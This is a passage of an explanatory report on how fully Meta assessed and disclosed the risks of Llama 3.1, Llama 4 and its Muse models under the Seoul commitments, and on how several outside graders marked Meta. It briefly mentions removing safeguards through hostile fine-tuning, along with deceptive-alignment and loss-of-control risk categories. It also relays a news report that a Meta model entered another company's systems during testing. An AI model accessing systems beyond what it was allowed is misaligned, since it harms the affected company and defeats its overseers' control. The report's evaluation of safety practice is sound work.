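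Meta published even less about modified versions of Llama 4. The card allows developers to fine-tune the models but doesn't mention testing them after hostile fine-tuning or with their refusals removed. For common uses such as chatbots, Meta evaluated Llama models together with the optional Llama Guard 3 filter. Meta also released pretrained versions that had not gone through the later safety fine-tuning, so an attacker could start with one of these instead of trying to remove the safeguards from the chat model.

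Neither document gives risk results for Behemoth, which Meta was still training but already describing as one of the world's smartest language models. Meta used Behemoth to train Maverick through distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. Tests on Maverick would be the best evidence of what it had learned, but they wouldn't show what Behemoth could do. Meta may have assessed Behemoth during training, but it did not publish an assessment with the launch.

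### The five checks applied

In the table below, "documented" means Meta published enough detail to show it did the work. "Asserted without results" means Meta described the work but not what it found, and "not found" means Meta's papers, model cards and launch posts contain no evidence of the work.

| Check | Llama 3.1 405B | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Documented: Meta published results on the day of release | Asserted without results: the card describes tests but gives no dates |
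| Content | Documented: results on capabilities, misuse and filters, but no tests after hostile fine-tuning | Asserted without results, apart from one conclusion on cyberattacks |
| Outside results | Asserted without results: external experts helped, but Meta gives no separate findings from them | Not found |
| Lifecycle | Documented in part: red teaming of early versions, but no assessment before training | Asserted without results: repeated red teaming, with lessons fed back into training |
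| Public record | Documented: methods and findings, but no scores from the weapons study | Asserted without results: methods, but no data to check |

The marks for timing differ because Meta could not have published the Llama 3.1 results on release day without running the tests first. A general description of tests, like the one for Llama 4, is weaker evidence that testing came before release, but there is no sign that Meta skipped the assessment.

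The mark for outside results on Llama 3.1 could be higher, because Meta reported that external experts helped with the weapons study, and their work presumably shaped its published conclusion. But Meta did not name the experts, and it is unclear how freely they could have disagreed with the company. Helping with a company's own study also arguably falls short of the independent evaluation that Commitment I mentions.

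Meta may have tested Llama 4 as thoroughly as Llama 3.1, but security is a poor reason for withholding Llama 4's overall result on chemical and biological weapons. Meta published that result for Llama 3.1 in a few sentences that would not help an attacker.

### Muse

Meta published much fuller risk reports for its 2026 models. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* covers chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control. Meta tested the model before and after adding safeguards, and judged the remaining risk acceptable for use within its Meta AI assistant. Meta reran some of the tests on a version that reasons for longer and coordinates several agents. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* rates that version as "moderate or lower risk".

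In July 2026, Meta reported in its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* that the model had reached the high-risk threshold before mitigation, though not for loss of control. Meta released the model after concluding that safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate or lower in every domain.

When Meta launched Muse Wonder on 12 October, a model card was due that day and a fuller report was still to come, Fried reported in *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

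*We hope to sign the agreement soon* (Hale, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the White House urged Meta to submit its models for voluntary government review, as OpenAI and Google were already doing. It is unclear whether Meta has since agreed. In August, CNN reported that a Meta model had entered another company's systems during a test (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026).

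## How the Seoul Tracker and other graders marked Meta

Several organisations have graded Meta's safety work since it signed the Seoul commitments, and most of the marks are poor, but few relate directly to Commitment I. The Midas Project's Seoul Tracker mainly grades written policies, and it published its verdict on Meta two months before Llama 4. The closest match is the Future of Life Institute's grade for risk assessment. The *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave Meta a D in that category, and the next edition, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), gave it a D+. Even these grades partly reflect how little Meta had published.

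### The Seoul Tracker

The Midas Project launched the Seoul Tracker, an online report card, on 10 February 2025, the day the safety frameworks were due. Tyler Johnston, the group's executive director, announced it on the forum LessWrong. The letter grades reflect the quality of each company's commitments as written and, where there is evidence, as implemented. Johnston asked readers not to take the grades too seriously and to treat them as "one opinionated take".

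Nine days later, The Midas Project announced its results for the sixteen original signatories. Ten of them, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had failed to "publicly fulfill every component" of the commitment. Six companies received an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. The press release doesn't include Meta's grade, the components Meta missed, or how the components determine a letter grade.

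The wording means that Meta fell short on at least one component, not necessarily all of them. Because it includes the word "publicly", a company could privately do what it promised and still lose marks.

Some comments suggest what counted against Meta. The Midas Project found risk thresholds vague and incomplete at every company. It also credited many companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with addressing model autonomy and deceptive alignment (a model behaving well in training while pursuing other goals) as well as misuse, whereas Meta's 2025 framework covered only misuse. Johnston had separately objected to the phrase "commercially practicable" in Meta's framework, and asked whether policies with such disclaimers "really count as fulfilling a commitment".

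Other observers gave Meta a passing mark for the same framework. The Center for AI Policy wrote that Meta "should be commended for fulfilling their commitments" before listing its objections. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* counted a signatory as failing if it had published no framework, a test that Meta passes. These observers checked whether Meta had published a framework, while the Midas Project checked whether the framework contained everything Meta had promised. The Midas Project's approach is closer to the Seoul text, which specifies some of the contents, such as thresholds for intolerable risk and explicit processes for models that reach them.

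### Does the tracker cover Commitment I?

On its home page, The Midas Project describes the pledge as a promise to implement "red line" risk evaluation policies, and says the tracker covers the pledge's "five key components". Five of the Seoul commitments concern identifying and managing risk, so one component may well correspond to Commitment I. Even then, the grade would depend mainly on whether Meta's policy provides for assessments. Johnston did allow for evidence of implementation, and Meta's studies of Llama 3.1 were available by then, but the press release doesn't discuss any company's individual models.

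The February 2025 verdict is decent evidence about Meta's framework but almost none about Llama 4, which Meta released that April. Johnston planned to update the tracker when companies released or modified their policies. Meta didn't replace its framework until April 2026, so the launch of Llama 4 would not by itself have prompted a new grade. The home page still described the deadline as having "now arrived" after the group had added later projects to it.

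This limit matters because people outside the field use the tracker. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations agency for digital technologies, cites it in an account of the Seoul pledges.

Stelling and colleagues, of the nonprofit SaferAI, also graded written policies, but with a more explicit method. They scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. The scores measure what each framework commits a company to do, so even a perfect score would not show that the company had done it. The commitments still matter, because new laws increasingly use these frameworks to hold companies to account.

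### Stanford's marks for disclosure

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) examined Meta's disclosures about Llama 4 for its December 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index. CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* gives each indicator one point or none, with a reason for each score.

| Indicator | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Risks considered | 1 | The model card lists them |
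| Risk evaluation | 0 | Meta describes assessing residual risk but gives no results |
| Outside evaluation before deployment | 0 | Meta discloses nothing about it |
| Parties contracted to evaluate risks | 0 | Meta discloses nothing about them |
| Effect of mitigations | 0 | Meta gives no results from before and after applying them |
| Risk thresholds | 1 | The Frontier AI Framework sets them out |

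Meta received the two zeros for outside evaluation of Llama 4 because it didn't say whether it had used outsiders. CRFM awards the point for evaluation before deployment if a company either names its evaluators and the terms they worked under or discloses that it had none. The indicator on contractors works the same way. Meta could have earned both points by stating that it had used no outsiders, so the zeros don't mean that nobody outside the company tested the model.

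For risk evaluation, CRFM wanted precise figures on most of the risks the developer lists. Its sample answer gives the attack success rate for each type of risk, such as 0.12 for bioweapons design. Meta's one published conclusion about Llama 4 concerns cyberattacks, only one of the card's three critical risks, and includes no figure. The Llama 3.1 papers, with their numbers on hacking and phishing, would have come much closer to meeting this standard.

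The same model card did earn Meta the point for capabilities, because it reports Llama 4's scores on more than a dozen benchmarks for skills such as coding, mathematics and image understanding.

CRFM can be strict. It considered Llama Guard 4, Meta's newer filter, as evidence of mitigations but gave no credit for it, because the filter is a separate model that checks prompts and responses, and the indicator concerns changes to the model itself. This distinction is right for open-weight models, where the filter is optional, though it might seem pedantic for a closed model.

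### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. Twice a year it asks a panel of independent experts to grade the leading AI companies from A+ to F. For risk assessment, the panel is supposed to judge "implemented assessments, not stated commitments", which is close to what Commitment I requires.

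That grade rests on six indicators. Three concern the company's own work: its tests for dangerous capabilities, how openly it describes its efforts to draw out a model's full abilities in those tests, and its uplift trials with human participants. The other three are independent review of the company's evaluations, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who report flaws. Together the six cover much of the content and outside results checks, but none is specifically about assessing a model before or during training.

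| Area | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D | D+ |
| Safety frameworks | D+ | C- |
| Information sharing | D- | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | D | D+ |
| Current harms | D+ | D- |
| Existential safety | F | F |
| Overall | D, sixth of eight | D+, fourth of nine |

The overall grade is a poor guide to compliance with the Seoul pledge because it averages in areas that Commitment I doesn't cover. One such area, existential safety, includes plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Fortune (2025) that reviewers found it "kind of jarring" that companies were pursuing superintelligence without such a plan. Lacking one may be a serious failing, but a company could still have tested its current models properly.

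The December grade is the relevant one for Llama 4, which was Meta's latest major release when the institute stopped collecting evidence on 8 November 2025. But the institute's list of the flagship models it evaluated includes none from Meta. The institute explained that Meta did not then have a model "at the highest capability frontier", and that it was keeping Meta in the index for one more edition because of the company's investment in superintelligence research. This is evidence that Llama 4 was not a frontier model by late 2025, but it doesn't settle whether Llama 4 was one in April.

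The July grade covers evidence up to 3 June 2026, so it probably reflects Muse Spark more than any Llama model. The improvement was only a third of a grade, which could easily come from the change in the panel between editions, since reviewers were free to weigh the indicators as they saw fit. Anthropic and OpenAI both fell from B to C+ on risk assessment over the same period.

The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, but its advice to Meta indicates what the panel found lacking. In 2025 it told the company to make its risk assessments broader, deeper and more rigorous, to clarify its methods, and to share better internal and external evaluations. It also asked for a more substantive model card and more caution about releasing weights. In 2026 it credited Meta with more detailed threat modelling and with rewards for reporting flaws that bear on catastrophic risk, but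 it still wanted measurable thresholds and a way to audit whether Meta follows its framework.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't fully tell how much of the D reflects weak testing and how much reflects missing information, because companies control what they disclose. It tries to fill the gaps with a survey, which includes six questions on outside safety testing before deployment. Five of the eight companies answered the survey for the December 2025 edition. Meta didn't, though it did answer for the 2026 edition. The earlier grade may therefore understate the testing that Meta did on Llama 4, but Meta could easily have corrected this by answering the survey.

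### One framework, four marks

The Frontier AI Framework earned very different marks depending on what the grader assessed. It passes if the test is only whether Meta has published a policy, and METR lists Meta among the twelve companies that have. Stanford CRFM gave the framework the point for risk thresholds because it discloses which outcomes Meta is worried about and what happens when a model reaches each risk level.

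CRFM also considered the framework as evidence for the risk evaluation indicator, using the passage in which a leadership team reviews the residual risk and decides on release. This time it gave Meta a zero, because it wanted the results of the assessments behind the decision and the passage describes only how Meta makes it.

The Future of Life Institute's panel judged the quality of the method, using indicators that SaferAI developed, and gave Meta's framework a D+. The institute called the framework relatively comprehensive and noted that Meta was the only company with thresholds based on outcomes. But it considered the trigger for mitigation too high and found it unclear who had the authority to make decisions.

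These marks are compatible. A policy can be public and have clear thresholds that are set in the wrong place, and Meta can describe its procedure in full without publishing any results. The marks do not establish whether Meta assessed Llama 4. Even the institute's indicator named after the Seoul commitments is about whether companies develop safety frameworks.

### Did Meta retreat from its commitments?

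The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally when they approached their red lines. Reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" and argued that it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

The institute doesn't identify in its summary what Meta changed. The most likely candidate is the second version of Meta's framework, which replaced the label "Stop development" with "Develop with Mitigations". The new label is weaker, although the rule under it is stricter in one respect. In its recommendations, the institute urged Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but not Meta, to reverse their retreats on pausing, which suggests that Meta was not the main offender.

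The charge concerns a different Seoul promise, in which companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. A company could weaken that promise and still assess every model before release. The reviewers who criticised Meta's retreat also raised its safety framework's grade from D+ to C-, so they evidently did not think the new version was worse overall.
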